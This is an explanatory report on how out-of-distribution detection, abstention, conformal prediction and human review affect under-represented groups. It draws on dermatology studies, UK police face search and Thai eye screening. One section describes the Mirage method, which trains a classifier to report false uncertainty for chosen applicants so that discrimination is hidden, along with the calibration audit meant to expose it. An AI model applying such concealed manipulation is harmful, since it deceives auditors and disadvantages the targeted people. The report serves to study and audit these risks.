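A detector of new classes is meant to catch a different failure from the one in Google Photos. It should accept a photo of a person with dark skin, because "person" is a known class, but the classifier could still label the photo "gorilla".

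OpenOOD v1.5 follows the same reasoning in its "full-spectrum" tests, which count images of known classes as ordinary even when their appearance has changed. These tests have proved difficult for all current methods. They use distorted images, different artistic styles and a newly collected version of ImageNet, so they don't measure how well detectors work on images of different groups of people.

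A developer might still want a warning about unfamiliar faces. Hodge and colleagues count a rare traffic sign as OOD for the model, even though the car is supposed to read it. *Face4FairShifts* (2025), a benchmark of face images, treats faces with a changed appearance as OOD in one task, but in another it treats them as ordinary and only new classes as OOD.

Distance-based scores may flag members of a rare group more often than members of a common one. Suppose group A supplies 95% of the training photos of people and group B 5%, and the average features of the two groups are a distance D apart. The average for the whole "person" class then lies 0.05D from the centre of group A and 0.95D from the centre of group B. The second distance is 19 times the first, or 361 times when squared, as in the Mahalanobis score. Variation within each group adds to both distances and makes the real ratio smaller.

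The nearest-neighbour score has a similar weakness. If k is 50 but only 20 training photos resemble the new one, the 50th nearest must be a different kind of photo.

Vision-language detectors could flag images of a group of people because of associations learned in training. If a developer used "gorilla" and other animal names as captions for out-of-distribution images, a detector based on CLIP would probably flag many of the photos of Black people that CLIP gave non-human labels in OpenAI's test.

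### Tests by skin tone

Few researchers have tested detectors by skin tone, and the available tests are from dermatology. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Dermatology using Input Perturbation and Subset Scanning*, Kim, Tadesse and colleagues (2021) trained a classifier on a collection of images showing mostly light skin. They then tested six detectors on two unseen diseases and on photos from another collection. They used software to estimate skin tone from the pixels. In 13 of 18 comparisons, the detectors recognised out-of-distribution images of dark skin better than those of light skin.

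Most of this difference comes from very small samples. The two unseen diseases had only 10 and 9 pictures of dark skin, and dark skin had the higher AUROC in 10 of the 12 comparisons that used them. The other collection had 326 pictures of dark skin, and dark skin had the higher AUROC in three of its six comparisons.

A higher AUROC for dark skin would not necessarily mean that the detector works better on dark skin. Kim and colleagues divided only the OOD pictures by skin tone and compared each group with the same set of ordinary pictures, most of which showed light skin. A detector that simply treated dark skin as unusual would get a high AUROC for dark skin, but it would also raise more false alarms on ordinary pictures of dark skin. Kim and colleagues suggest that the lack of dark skin in the training data may explain their result.

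*Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* compared known and unseen conditions within each range of skin types, which is fairer. The table gives the AUROC of two detectors, each an ensemble of five networks.

| Skin type | Known cases | Unseen cases | Standard ensemble | More varied ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I–II (lightest) | 209 | 127 | 0.751 | 0.829 |
| III | 364 | 249 | 0.782 | 0.843 |
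| IV | 333 | 215 | 0.771 | 0.848 |
| V–VI (darkest) | 28 | 18 | 0.773 | 0.943 |

The detectors did at least as well on the darkest skin as on the lightest. But with only 46 cases, the figure of 0.773 could be off by about 0.14 in either direction by chance.

Even a large study of this kind could miss different false alarm rates between groups. Suppose ordinary pictures score 1 and OOD pictures score 3 in group A, while in group B they score 4 and 6. The AUROC is a perfect 1 within each group, but a shared threshold of 2 would flag every picture from group B. To find this problem, a developer has to apply the same threshold to every group and report the share of ordinary pictures flagged in each. Neither dermatology test reports that figure. *Unsupervised Approaches for Out-Of-Distribution Dermoscopic Lesion Detection* (2021) warns that researchers need to test detectors on more skin colours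 before anyone uses them in practice.

### The harm of marking a group as abnormal

Research on anomaly detection, which looks for unusual members of a collection, does compare how often detectors flag different groups. Livanos and Davidson (2024), in *Foundations for Unfairness in Anomaly Detection*, tested two detectors on about 63,000 photos of well-known people. One was an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a short list of numbers and then tries to rebuild it. Its score is the rebuilding error:

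S(x) = ‖x − rebuilt x‖²

Because the list is short, the network tends to use it for features that many pictures share, so pictures with rare features have larger errors. The other detector measures how far a picture's features are from a single central point.

Zhang and Davidson earlier described the anomalies in celebrity photos as overwhelmingly men and people of colour. Livanos and Davidson later found more mixed results. They compared flag rates for 111 attributes, such as gender and hair colour, and found a difference of less than 20% in over 70% of cases. Fewer than 2% of groups, including people tagged "chubby" and people wearing hats, had unequal rates with every detector and collection.

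Large gaps often depended on a particular combination of detector and data. In one collection, the autoencoder flagged people with beards 3.2 times as often as others, while the second detector flagged them only 1.3 times as often. In the other collection, both ratios were about 1.1. A detector that is fair to a group on one dataset may therefore be unfair to it on another.

An average false alarm rate can conceal such a gap. In the example with one million photos, the detector flags 5% of ordinary photos. If one group supplies 5% of those photos and the detector flags 20% of that group's photos, it flags only 4.2% of everyone else's, so the group's false alarm rate is almost five times as high.

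The harm from these false alarms depends on how people use the detector. Livanos and Davidson mention systems that detect aggressive behaviour, where an unfair detector would wrongly single out members of a group as dangerous. A false alarm in a photo service would do less damage, but telling people that their faces look abnormal could insult them much as a wrong label does.

Developers also use anomaly detectors to clean training data by deleting unusual pictures. If they deleted the flagged photos in the example, the group's share of the ordinary photos would fall from 5% to 4.2%. A classifier trained on the remaining photos would have even fewer examples of the people who were already least represented.

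## What happens to under-represented groups when a classifier may decline to answer?

Confidence scores and the outputs of OOD detectors are numbers, so a developer has to choose the threshold at which the classifier gives no label. Abstaining prevents some wrong answers but also withholds some right ones, so the best threshold depends on how harmful a wrong answer is compared with no answer.

### When abstaining costs less than answering

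C. K. Chow, who studied machines that recognise printed characters, worked out the optimal rule in papers from 1957 and 1970. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, state it for the simplest case. A wrong label costs 1, a correct label costs nothing, and abstaining costs c, a number between 0 and 0.5. If the most likely label has a probability p of being correct, the expected cost of giving it is

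(1 − p) × 1 + p × 0 = 1 − p

Abstaining costs c whatever the picture shows, so the classifier should abstain when 1 − p is at least c, which means

p ≤ 1 − c

If c is 0.2, the classifier should answer only when p is above 80%. Estimating p at 96% instead of 88% would not change the decision, but estimating it at 85% instead of 75% would.

Abstaining can also do more harm on some images than on others. A missing tag on a holiday photo hardly matters to its owner, but an X-ray that waits for a doctor may delay treatment. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of the rule that allows for this difference.

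### Labels that do unequal harm

The basic rule treats all mistakes as equally bad. Suppose instead that a correct label brings a gain of G, a wrong one does harm of H, and abstaining does neither. If q is the probability that the label is wrong, showing it is worthwhile when

(1 − q) × G > q × H, or q < G / (G + H)

If the harm from a wrong label is 10,000 times the gain from a correct one, the service should show the label only when the chance of error is below 1/10,001, or about 1 in 10,000.

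Even a label like "gorilla" can be wrong harmlessly, as when the picture shows a chimpanzee. *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (2011) extends Chow's rule to penalties that depend on both the true class and the answer. Under such a rule, a correct "gorilla" could be worth 1 point, while the same label could carry a penalty of 1 point on a chimpanzee and 10,000 on a person.

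| Probability of gorilla | Probability of chimpanzee | Probability of person | Expected value of showing "gorilla" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 2.98% | 0.02% | 0.97 − 0.03 − 2.00 = −1.06 |
| 60% | 39.999% | 0.001% | 0.60 − 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.10 |

The service should withhold the label from the first picture, despite 97% confidence, and show it on the second. The decision depends almost entirely on the small probability the classifier assigns to "person", which an ordinary confidence threshold does not use.

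Such a rule needs very accurate probabilities, and Charoenphakdee and colleagues warn that highly flexible models can estimate them unreliably. Their method avoids estimating exact probabilities by training a separate classifier for each label to determine only whether that label's probability exceeds 1 − c. But these classifiers learn from the same pictures, so the method adds no information about a group missing from those pictures.

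Checking a very low error rate also takes a lot of data. If a classifier makes no mistakes on n test pictures, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. To confirm an error rate below 1 in 10,000 for one group, a developer would need about 30,000 pictures of that group without a single mistake. With 1,000 pictures and no mistakes, the rate could still be 30 times that limit. The developer is therefore least able to justify showing the label for the group with the least data. Google removed the "gorilla" label altogether, so it did not need to verify such an error rate.

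### How abstaining can lower a group's accuracy

Most developers use selective classification rather than assigning a penalty to every mistake. The classifier answers only when its confidence reaches a threshold, and the share of pictures it answers is called its coverage. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, but developers hope it also raises accuracy on the pictures the classifier still answers.

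That hope can be wrong for one group even when it is right on average. In this invented example, a classifier is tested on 1,000 pictures of group A and 100 of group B.

| | A, right | A, wrong | B, right | B, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence below the threshold | 60 | 40 | 25 | 15 |
| Confidence above the threshold | 880 | 20 | 20 | 40 |

If the classifier answers every time, it is right on 94% of group A, 45% of group B and 89.5% of all pictures. If it abstains when its confidence is below the threshold, accuracy on the pictures it still answers rises to 97.8% for group A and 93.8% overall but falls to 33.3% for group B. Most of the errors on group B are confident, so abstaining removes more right answers than wrong ones from that group.

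Jones and colleagues looked for this effect in five datasets: Waterbirds, the CelebA hair-colour task, the chest X-rays with tubes, and two collections of text, one of them online comments. As the classifiers abstained more, average accuracy rose on all five, but accuracy on the worst group fell on CelebA. On Waterbirds, the X-rays and the online comments, worst-group accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell.

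On the remaining task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, abstaining on half the examples raised accuracy from 65% to 75% on the worst group and from 77% to 95% on the second-worst. Accuracy rose for every group, but the gap between these two grew from 12 to 20 percentage points.

To explain these results, Jones and colleagues gave each prediction a margin, which equals the confidence score if the answer is right and minus the score if it is wrong. (They rescale confidence so that a 50/50 guess between two labels scores zero.) A threshold of τ removes all predictions with margins between −τ and τ. Accuracy on the rest is

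share of margins above τ / (share above τ + share below −τ)

The table shows a group's accuracy if its margins follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred slightly above or slightly below zero.

| Threshold τ | Centre at +0.5 | Centre at −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (always answer) | 69.1% | 30.9% |
| 1 | 82.2% | 17.8% |
| 2 | 91.5% | 8.5% |

When a group's margins are centred below zero, its wrong answers extend further from zero than its right ones, so a higher threshold leaves mostly errors. Jones and colleagues proved that for a broad family of symmetric margin distributions, accuracy rises with the threshold if it starts above 50% and falls if it starts below. Accuracy for blond men in CelebA started below 50%. It started above 50% for the worst groups in Waterbirds and the X-rays, but their margins had a long tail of confident errors, so the proof does not apply to them.

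Jones and colleagues also compared each classifier with an imaginary one that keeps the same total numbers of right and wrong answers but chooses which ones to keep at random, without regard to group. In the invented example, random selection would raise accuracy on group B from 45% to about 59%, instead of lowering it to 33%. The real classifiers did substantially worse than the random comparison on their worst groups. Measuring confidence with Monte Carlo dropout gave similar but slightly worse results.

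Recalibration alone cannot correct errors in how confidence ranks the pictures, as Rabanser explains in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), a doctoral thesis on selective classification.

Jones and colleagues got better results by training the classifiers with group DRO, which emphasises the group with the highest loss. Worst-group accuracy then consistently improved as coverage fell, at a rate close to that of the random comparison. Group DRO had made the groups' margins much more similar, although it minimises only the training loss.

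Abstaining more can also raise the worst group's error in newer models. *The Margin Knows the Background* (Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta, 2026) tested two versions of CLIP and a similar model called SigLIP on Waterbirds without further training. This happened in all three models when they chose between the plain names "waterbird" and "landbird". For OpenAI's CLIP, lowering the target coverage from 90% to 70% reduced the overall error from 27.9% to 24.6% but increased the worst group's error from 57.2% to 60.8%.

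The models did better when they chose among 200 bird species and the researchers then combined the results into the two classes. Abstaining now lowered the worst group's error, but when the models answered about 80% of all pictures, they answered only 60% to 67% of the pictures in the group they answered least.

Sahoo and colleagues narrowed this difference to between 4 and 6 points by thresholding the highest raw score instead of the gap between the two highest scores, but the overall error rose by about two points. On a second dataset, with everyday objects in different settings, the same change raised the error in the worst setting by 5 to 7 points. On that dataset, the change worked no better for OpenAI's CLIP than adding random noise to the original score, which also evens out coverage. These groups were backgrounds and settings, so the results do not show how evenly the models would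 answer for pictures of different people.

### A list of labels instead of one

A classifier that is unsure can also give a list of possible labels. Conformal prediction chooses the list so that it contains the correct label at a rate the developer sets in advance, such as 90%. Researchers call this rate "coverage", but they also use that word for the share of pictures a classifier answers, so "inclusion rate" is clearer.

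Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, describe the steps. The developer sets aside n labelled pictures that the classifier did not train on. Each gets a score that is higher when the classifier did worse, such as 1 minus the probability of the correct label. The developer sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position

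(n + 1) × 0.9, rounded up

as the threshold. For a new picture, the list contains every label that scores no higher than the threshold.

With 99 pictures, the threshold is the 90th score. If that score is 0.85, the list includes every label with a probability of at least 15%. A photo with probabilities of 55% for "person", 30% for "statue", 10% for "gorilla" and 5% for "dog" would get the list "person, statue".

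The method works because the correct label's score for a new picture from the same distribution is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible positions among the 99 sorted scores. It therefore has a 90% chance of taking one of the lowest 90 positions. This holds even if the classifier is inaccurate or its training data is unrepresentative, although a poor classifier produces longer lists of labels.

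But the guarantee is an average over all pictures. If group A supplies 95% of the pictures and group B supplies 5%, the lists could include the correct label for 92% of A's pictures and only 52% of B's and still meet a 90% guarantee, since 0.95 × 92% + 0.05 × 52% = 90%.

The guarantee also holds only if new pictures come from the same distribution as those used to set the threshold. If group B grew to 40% of users, the overall rate in this example would fall to 0.6 × 92% + 0.4 × 52% = 76%. The lists would look the same as before, so users would have no sign that the 90% guarantee no longer held.

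A variant called Mondrian conformal prediction sets a separate threshold for each group, using only that group's pictures. It can guarantee 90% for each group, but the actual inclusion rate varies widely when a group has few pictures. With 19 pictures, it would lie between about 77% and 98% nine times out of ten. With eight, the formula requires a ninth score, which does not exist, so every list would have to contain every label. The developer also has to know which group each new picture belongs to, so a photo service would have to ask its users about race or guess it from their faces. A guarantee for every individual picture would avoid the need for groups, but mathematicians have proved this impossible without assumptions about the data.

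### Equal inclusion rates, unequal help

Cresswell and colleagues tested whether lists help people decide, in a study with 600 participants and three tasks. In the picture task, participants saw a photo of a person for one second and chose one of 20 occupations. Some had no help, while others saw lists made with CLIP. The table shows how the lists changed the odds of a correct answer, where 1 means no change.

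| Apparent age of person in photo | Standard lists | Lists with a separate threshold for each age group |
|---|---|---|
| Younger | 1.34 | 1.37 |
| Middle | 1.20 | 1.19 |
| Older | 1.08 | 0.91 |
| Unknown | 1.06 | 0.91 |

Separate thresholds reduced the largest difference in inclusion rates from 11.4 points to 2.6. But the benefit of seeing the lists became less equal across groups, and people who saw them for older faces did slightly worse than people who had no help.

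The reason seems to be the length of the lists. A classifier that is less accurate on one group must give that group longer lists to reach the same inclusion rate. The largest difference in average length between age groups rose from 0.75 labels to 3.16. Across the experiments, differences in length tracked differences in benefit much more closely than differences in inclusion rates did.

The estimates for older faces were too imprecise to rule out chance. However, separate thresholds also made the benefit less equal in the other two tasks, which used written biographies and voice recordings. The pattern across all three tasks is therefore more convincing than any single estimate.

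Cresswell and colleagues recommend making the lists equally long for all groups. The lists would then omit the correct label more often for the group on which the classifier is weaker. That may be acceptable when volunteers guess occupations, but a doctor trying to rule out cancer may prefer a long list to one that leaves out cancer.

The skin-lesion study by Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggests that such differences in list length could arise in medicine. Their lists were meant to include the correct label 80% of the time. Most lists had one or two labels in the dataset of mostly white patients, but several in the dataset of Asian patients, so a doctor would have received less specific advice about the Asian patients.

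Ethnicity may not be the reason for the longer lists, because the second dataset has 12 possible diagnoses and the first has only 8. Separate classifiers for the two datasets were about equally accurate, at 70.3% and 68.8%. The study does not report how often each group's lists contained the right diagnosis, so it cannot show whether the longer lists were as reliable as the shorter ones.

### When one group has to wait for a person

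When a classifier declines to answer, many services pass the case to an employee. In the invented example, the classifier declined to classify 10% of pictures from group A and 40% from group B. If an employee reviewed the declined pictures, people in group B would have to wait for a human decision four times as often.

Uncertainty does not always concentrate in one group. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) examined models that predict whether pupils will answer a mathematics question correctly. With a target of 20% abstention, the models abstained on 19% to 22% of cases for every gender. The rate varied more by school year, from 15% to 18% in years 5 to 8 to 22% to 29% in years 9 to 11. The paper attributes this difference to harder questions for older pupils and does not classify it as unfair.

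Developers can set the abstention rate for each group directly. In *Classification with abstention but without disparities*, Schreuder and Chzhen (2021) adjust an existing two-label classifier to meet these rates and to make the share of favourable answers equal across groups. The adjustment needs examples from each group but not their correct labels, so pictures of a small group are easier to collect for this purpose than for training.

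A classifier that abstains equally often for each group can still be less accurate for one of them. To answer 90% of group B in the invented example, the classifier would have to answer 30 of the 40 uncertain pictures. If it picked them at random, wrong labels for the group would rise from 40 to about 51. The method also allows a developer to send more of group B to human review instead. Schreuder and Chzhen warn that this assumes the reviewers are accurate and fair.

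*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) argues against abstaining on small groups merely because the model is unsure about them. Its method relies on the broader groups that contain a small group, and abstains only when the evidence rules out every consistent prediction. This avoids penalising a group for its size, but it could carry over the broader group's errors if the small group is different.

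### Abstaining or warning under UK law

Sargeant and colleagues examine whether sending uncertain cases to human review could be unlawful in the United Kingdom, using loan applications and predictions of reoffending as examples. They compare "selective abstention", in which the system hides an uncertain prediction from the person who decides, with "selective friction", in which that person sees the prediction with a yellow flag.

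The Equality Act 2010 prohibits direct discrimination, which means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Sargeant and colleagues think neither design is likely to count as direct discrimination, because uncertainty depends on too many other things to be a close stand-in for group membership.

Indirect discrimination is a more serious risk. It occurs when a neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. An abstention threshold applies to everyone, but it may send one group to slower manual decisions that vary from one employee to the next. Sargeant and colleagues argue that this difference in procedure counts as a disadvantage regardless of the final decisions.

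The organisation would then have to justify the threshold. Reducing errors is a legitimate aim, but the organisation would need evidence that people make fewer errors than the classifier on the uncertain cases. It would also have to explain why it did not choose a less harmful alternative, such as recalibrating the model, using separate thresholds for each group, or showing the prediction with a warning. The case against the organisation is stronger if the high uncertainty comes from poor calibration that it could have corrected.

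Sargeant and colleagues conclude that warning that a prediction is uncertain is legally safer than abstaining, because everyone goes through the same process and the decision-maker keeps the model's information. They do not claim that warnings lead to better decisions. A loan officer might see a favourable but uncertain prediction and refuse the loan because of the warning. If this happened more often to one group, the warning could itself be indirect discrimination.

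Their argument is harder to apply to photo tags. The Act covers services to the public, but a missing tag is a much smaller disadvantage than a delayed loan. Showing "gorilla" with a yellow flag would also be almost as insulting as showing it without one, so withholding a label like that is clearly better than adding a warning.

Public bodies have a further duty to consider equality before they use such a system. In the Bridges case, the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached this duty by not taking reasonable steps to find out whether its face recognition software was biased by race or sex. Nobody had to prove that the software was biased. Private companies have no equivalent duty to investigate, so a person who suspects indirect discrimination by a company has to show the disadvantage first.

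### Making a classifier uncertain on purpose

An organisation could also use abstention to hide discrimination. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical lender that wants to avoid certain applicants. The lender marks them as "uncertain" and puts them through a long review that many will abandon, because rejecting them might attract a regulator's attention.

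Rabanser and colleagues built a training method, called Mirage, that makes this possible. For most people, the network trains in the usual way. For the people the lender has chosen, training pushes the network's probabilities towards these targets:

correct label: ε + (1 − ε)/C

each other label: (1 − ε)/C

Here C is the number of labels and ε is a small number that the lender picks. With two labels and ε = 0.1, the targets are 55% for the correct label and 45% for the other. The network still ranks the correct label first, so an accuracy test would not reveal the problem. But at a confidence threshold of 80%, the system would abstain on every applicant whose probabilities matched these targets.

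The researchers found that the method reliably raised uncertainty for the chosen inputs while accuracy stayed high. They also proved that someone can always modify a standard network to change its scores in a chosen region of inputs without changing its outputs elsewhere. An auditor therefore cannot rule out manipulation just by confirming that the scores came from the network.

The proposed remedy is to check calibration. If the network is right about 95% of the targeted applicants but reports only 55% confidence, the 40-point gap exposes the manipulation. The lender has to run the network on an auditor's reference data and supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that the scores came from the network in use without revealing the network.

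The audit depends on enough data about the targeted people. If they made up 1% of the reference data, a 40-point gap between confidence and accuracy for them would add only 0.4 points to the overall expected calibration error, so the auditor would also have to check calibration within separate confidence levels or groups. If the reference data included none of them, the audit would not detect the gap.

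A large gap between confidence and accuracy does not prove intent either, since a network can be underconfident by accident. And a company that had merely neglected to collect data on a group could pass the audit while turning away most of the group's members, because its classifier's low confidence on them would match its low accuracy.

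## What happens when a warning reaches the people who use the system?

Organisations that use image systems often respond to worries about errors by saying that a person checks the output. That person might be a police officer looking at a list of possible suspects, or a nurse who took a photo that the software refused to grade. How much protection this gives depends on what the person knows, how much time they have, and who bears the consequences of a mistake.

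### The UK police face search

British police can send a picture of an unknown suspect, from a security camera or a phone, to a trained operator. The government guide *Police use of facial recognition* explains that software then compares the picture with custody photos in the Police National Database. The operator checks the most similar faces and passes any likely match to an investigating officer. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, reports that there are over 16.5 million face records and that police made 252,798 of these retrospective searches in 2024.

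Face recognition software matches faces instead of labelling them, so its harmful mistake is the false positive, which puts an innocent person on a list of possible suspects. If the wanted person is not in the database, every name on the list is wrong, and the best result is an empty list. A similarity threshold allows an empty list by excluding weak matches, so it does the same job as abstention in a classifier.

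The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested this software for the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. The 401 volunteers came from the Police Cadets and from agencies for actors and extras. The laboratory searched for their faces among about 180,000 reference images. Nearly all of these were real custody photos, and they showed equal numbers of Asian, Black and White women and men. The volunteer's own photo was in the database for 3,513 searches and absent for 3,914.

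With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, so it could find people from every group. Results differed between groups once the laboratory applied a threshold. In the table, "found" is the share of searches for people in the database that returned the right person, and "false" is the share of searches for people not in the database that returned somebody.

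| Threshold | White, found | Asian, found | Black, found | White, false | Asian, false | Black, false | Black women, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.7% | 100.0% | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |
| 0.80 | 98.7% | 99.4% | 99.2% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.85 | 96.9% | 99.2% | 96.8% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 91.3% | 97.9% | 86.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

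At a threshold of 0.80, a search for a Black woman who was not in the database returned a wrong candidate about one time in ten. The rate for Black men was 0.4%, so most of the false positives for Black volunteers involved women. At 0.90 the false positives disappeared, but the software missed 13% of the Black volunteers it should have found, compared with 9% of the White volunteers.

The evidence that false positives are more common for Black women than for White women is much stronger than the evidence for the ratio of almost 100 to 1 that newspapers and campaigners have often repeated. Only 60 Black women took part, and their true rate at 0.80 could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 15%. The 0.1% rate for White women has an equally large standard error, as we would expect if a single volunteer had produced all the false matches.

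A single threshold also works better for some groups than others. Results for Asian volunteers at a threshold of 0.85 were about as good as those for White volunteers at 0.80, so a stricter threshold for Asian faces would remove most of that gap. A stricter threshold for Black volunteers would narrow the gap but still leave them with more errors of both kinds than White volunteers.

Like other audits, the test does not show that unrepresentative training data caused the differences. The laboratory did not examine the images that the developer, Cognitec, used to train the software. The volunteers all posed for the same kinds of photo, so worse cameras for one group probably did not cause the differences, but other causes are possible.

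### Who ends up on the list

A false match harms someone whose custody photo resembles the unknown person in the police picture, and who is usually of the same sex and ethnicity. Many of the wrong candidates will therefore come from the groups that police search for most often, even if the software is equally accurate for everyone.

The National Physical Laboratory estimated the combined effect by reweighting its searches to match the people police arrest. Black women made up about 1% of the arrests it used, but 9% of the wrong top candidates at a threshold of 0.70. White men made up 69% of arrests and 29% of the wrong candidates. Most of the people wrongly listed would still be men, because police arrest far more men than women.

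These figures do not apply directly to police work. The real database is about 90 times as large as the test one, so each picture has many more chances of resembling a stranger. Police pictures are also often worse than the volunteers' photos, and a blurred picture may get a low score even against the right person. The laboratory notes that users might have to adjust the threshold for this reason.

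### A stricter threshold that lasted a month

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. According to internal documents reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey, December 2025), the National Police Chiefs' Council then ordered a higher threshold. This greatly reduced the bias, but the share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit", and the council reversed the decision the following month.

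The Home Office and the council refused to tell the journalists which threshold is in use. Readers therefore cannot look up the old or new setting in the laboratory's results, and the 0.80 and 0.90 in the table may not match either setting.

The fall from 56% to 14% means that three in four of the searches that used to produce a possible match no longer did, but it doesn't show how many useful leads police lost. The stricter setting saved officers a lot of wasted work if most of the missing candidates were wrong, but let many suspects go unidentified if most were right. Forces could estimate the split by checking a sample of old searches whose outcome they know, but the published accounts don't include this estimate.

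The decision also affected two groups differently, which Chow's rule for abstaining does not take into account. The stricter threshold gave the forces fewer leads, while the looser one harmed people who were wrongly listed and had no part in the choice. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of face recognition at London's Metropolitan Police, told the journalists that convenience was "a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights".

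The public did not learn of the bias for more than a year. Home Office ministers first heard of it in October 2024, according to a government answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Police*. The data protection regulator heard about it only shortly before publication in December 2025, and that month a deputy commissioner called this disappointing.

 

The regulator, the ICO, was in regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies throughout, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). Police and crime commissioners, the elected officials who oversee forces, objected that the technology had gone into use without adequate safeguards (APCC, 2025).

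### The official reply and what inspectors found

The Home Office told Wilding and Boffey that it took the findings seriously and had already bought a new algorithm with "no statistically significant bias". It also stressed "human involvement in every step of the process". In its published response, *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5*, it likewise expressed confidence that training and working practices protect the public from the bias. But the laboratory had explicitly excluded review by operators from its test, so the government was relying on a safeguard that the test had not measured.

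As of November 2025, police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches. This is weak reassurance, because nobody knows how many people officers questioned after a false match.

The Home Office asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to examine the police's retrospective facial recognition (RFR) searches, and the inspectors published their findings in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which draws on The Guardian's coverage, quotes their finding that some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence". Some investigators made too few other enquiries before acting on a possible match. In a few cases, officers relied so heavily on the result that they took inappropriate action. Operators had also uploaded pictures that were blurred or showed several faces.

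These findings contradict the claim that review reliably protects people, but they do not show how often it fails. The inspectors also found that police did not always record their searches, according to *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software. Without a record, a person who becomes a suspect because of a face match cannot find that out, and nobody can count the mistakes.

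CaraComp also gives the inspectorate's figures for the year to 31 March 2026. Police made 291,341 searches, and 74% returned at least one possible match. That is far above the 14% under the stricter threshold, so most searches probably used a looser one, although the two figures may not cover exactly the same searches.

The replacement has taken longer than planned. In December 2025 the Home Office expected the new algorithm to be in operation in 2026, but in November 2026 it announced in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) that forces could start to roll it out "from next year". It also described the algorithm as "without bias". This is a stronger claim than the earlier one, because a test that finds no statistically significant difference can still miss a modest one. The government also plans a watchdog that could seek a court injunction against forces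 that break the rules.

### An eye-screening system that rejected a fifth of its photos

In the police case, the users loosened a threshold that gave them too few answers. Nurses in Thai clinics could not do this with Google's classifier for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. The nurses already photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to specialists, who could take up to ten weeks to reply. The classifier could give a result within minutes.

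*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes the system's use in 11 clinics. To avoid wrong diagnoses, the software did not grade photos that fell below a quality standard. In the first six months it rejected 393 of 1,838 photos, or 21%.

The software rejected photos mainly because of the conditions in which nurses took them. A good photo of the retina needs a wide pupil, and pupils widen in the dark, but only two of the clinics had a dedicated screening room that staff could darken. Some of the rejected photos had only a slight blur or a dark patch. The rejections frustrated nurses, who could sometimes read these photos themselves.

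Under the study's rules, a patient whose photo was rejected had to see a specialist, often at another hospital. For many patients this meant a long journey and a day without pay, even though their eyes might be healthy. Nurses spent extra time retaking photos, and some nurses discouraged patients from joining the study because they feared sending them on an unnecessary trip. Slow internet connections added to the delays. At one clinic, a two-hour outage cut the number of patients screened that day from 200 to 100.

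The software worked well by the standards of selective classification, because it rejected photos unlike the ones it was built for instead of classifying them. But the rejections burdened patients and nurses at the clinics with the poorest facilities, and a developer who looked only at accuracy on the accepted photos would not have seen this.

The researchers then kept the threshold for rejecting photos but changed what happened after a rejection. An eye specialist would review the rejected photos with the patients' medical records and decide who needed to travel.

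*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme* (Ruamviboonsuk et al., 2022) reported later results from the programme, covering 7,651 patients at nine Thai clinics. The software detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, and the retina specialists who reviewed the photos detected 84.8%. Both correctly cleared about 95% of the other patients.

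The clinics still referred 31.5% of patients, including people with signs of disease, poor eyesight or photos that could not be graded. The study's main accuracy figure therefore describes only part of what patients experienced. The study does show that a specialist's opinion is not automatically the safer one, which matters for any plan that relies on human review as the final safeguard.

### Do reviewers catch confident errors?

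Reviewing a face search is hard because the software lists the faces most similar to the picture, so the wrong candidates are all lookalikes. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) measured how accurately people review such lists in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, using a system that screens passport applications. Students made errors on more than half of the lists for adult faces. Passport officers who used the system in their daily work did no better, so practice alone did not produce skilled review. Specially trained facial examiners did 20 percentage points better, which shows that skilled review is possible.

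Even reviewers who are equally good at rejecting wrong candidates for every group would not change the ratio of errors between groups. At the 0.80 threshold in the British test, 1,000 searches for Black women who were not in the database would return wrong candidates in about 99 cases, compared with about 1 case for White women. If reviewers rejected half of the wrong candidates for each group, about 50 and 0.5 would remain, which is the same ratio.

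However, reviewers may not be equally accurate with every group. Meissner and Brigham (2001), in *Thirty Years of Investigating the Own-Race Bias in Memory for Faces*, combined studies with nearly 5,000 participants and found that people were 1.56 times as likely to mistake a new face for one they had seen if it belonged to someone of another race. Those studies tested memory rather than side-by-side comparison of photos, but they give a reason to test police operators on faces from several groups.

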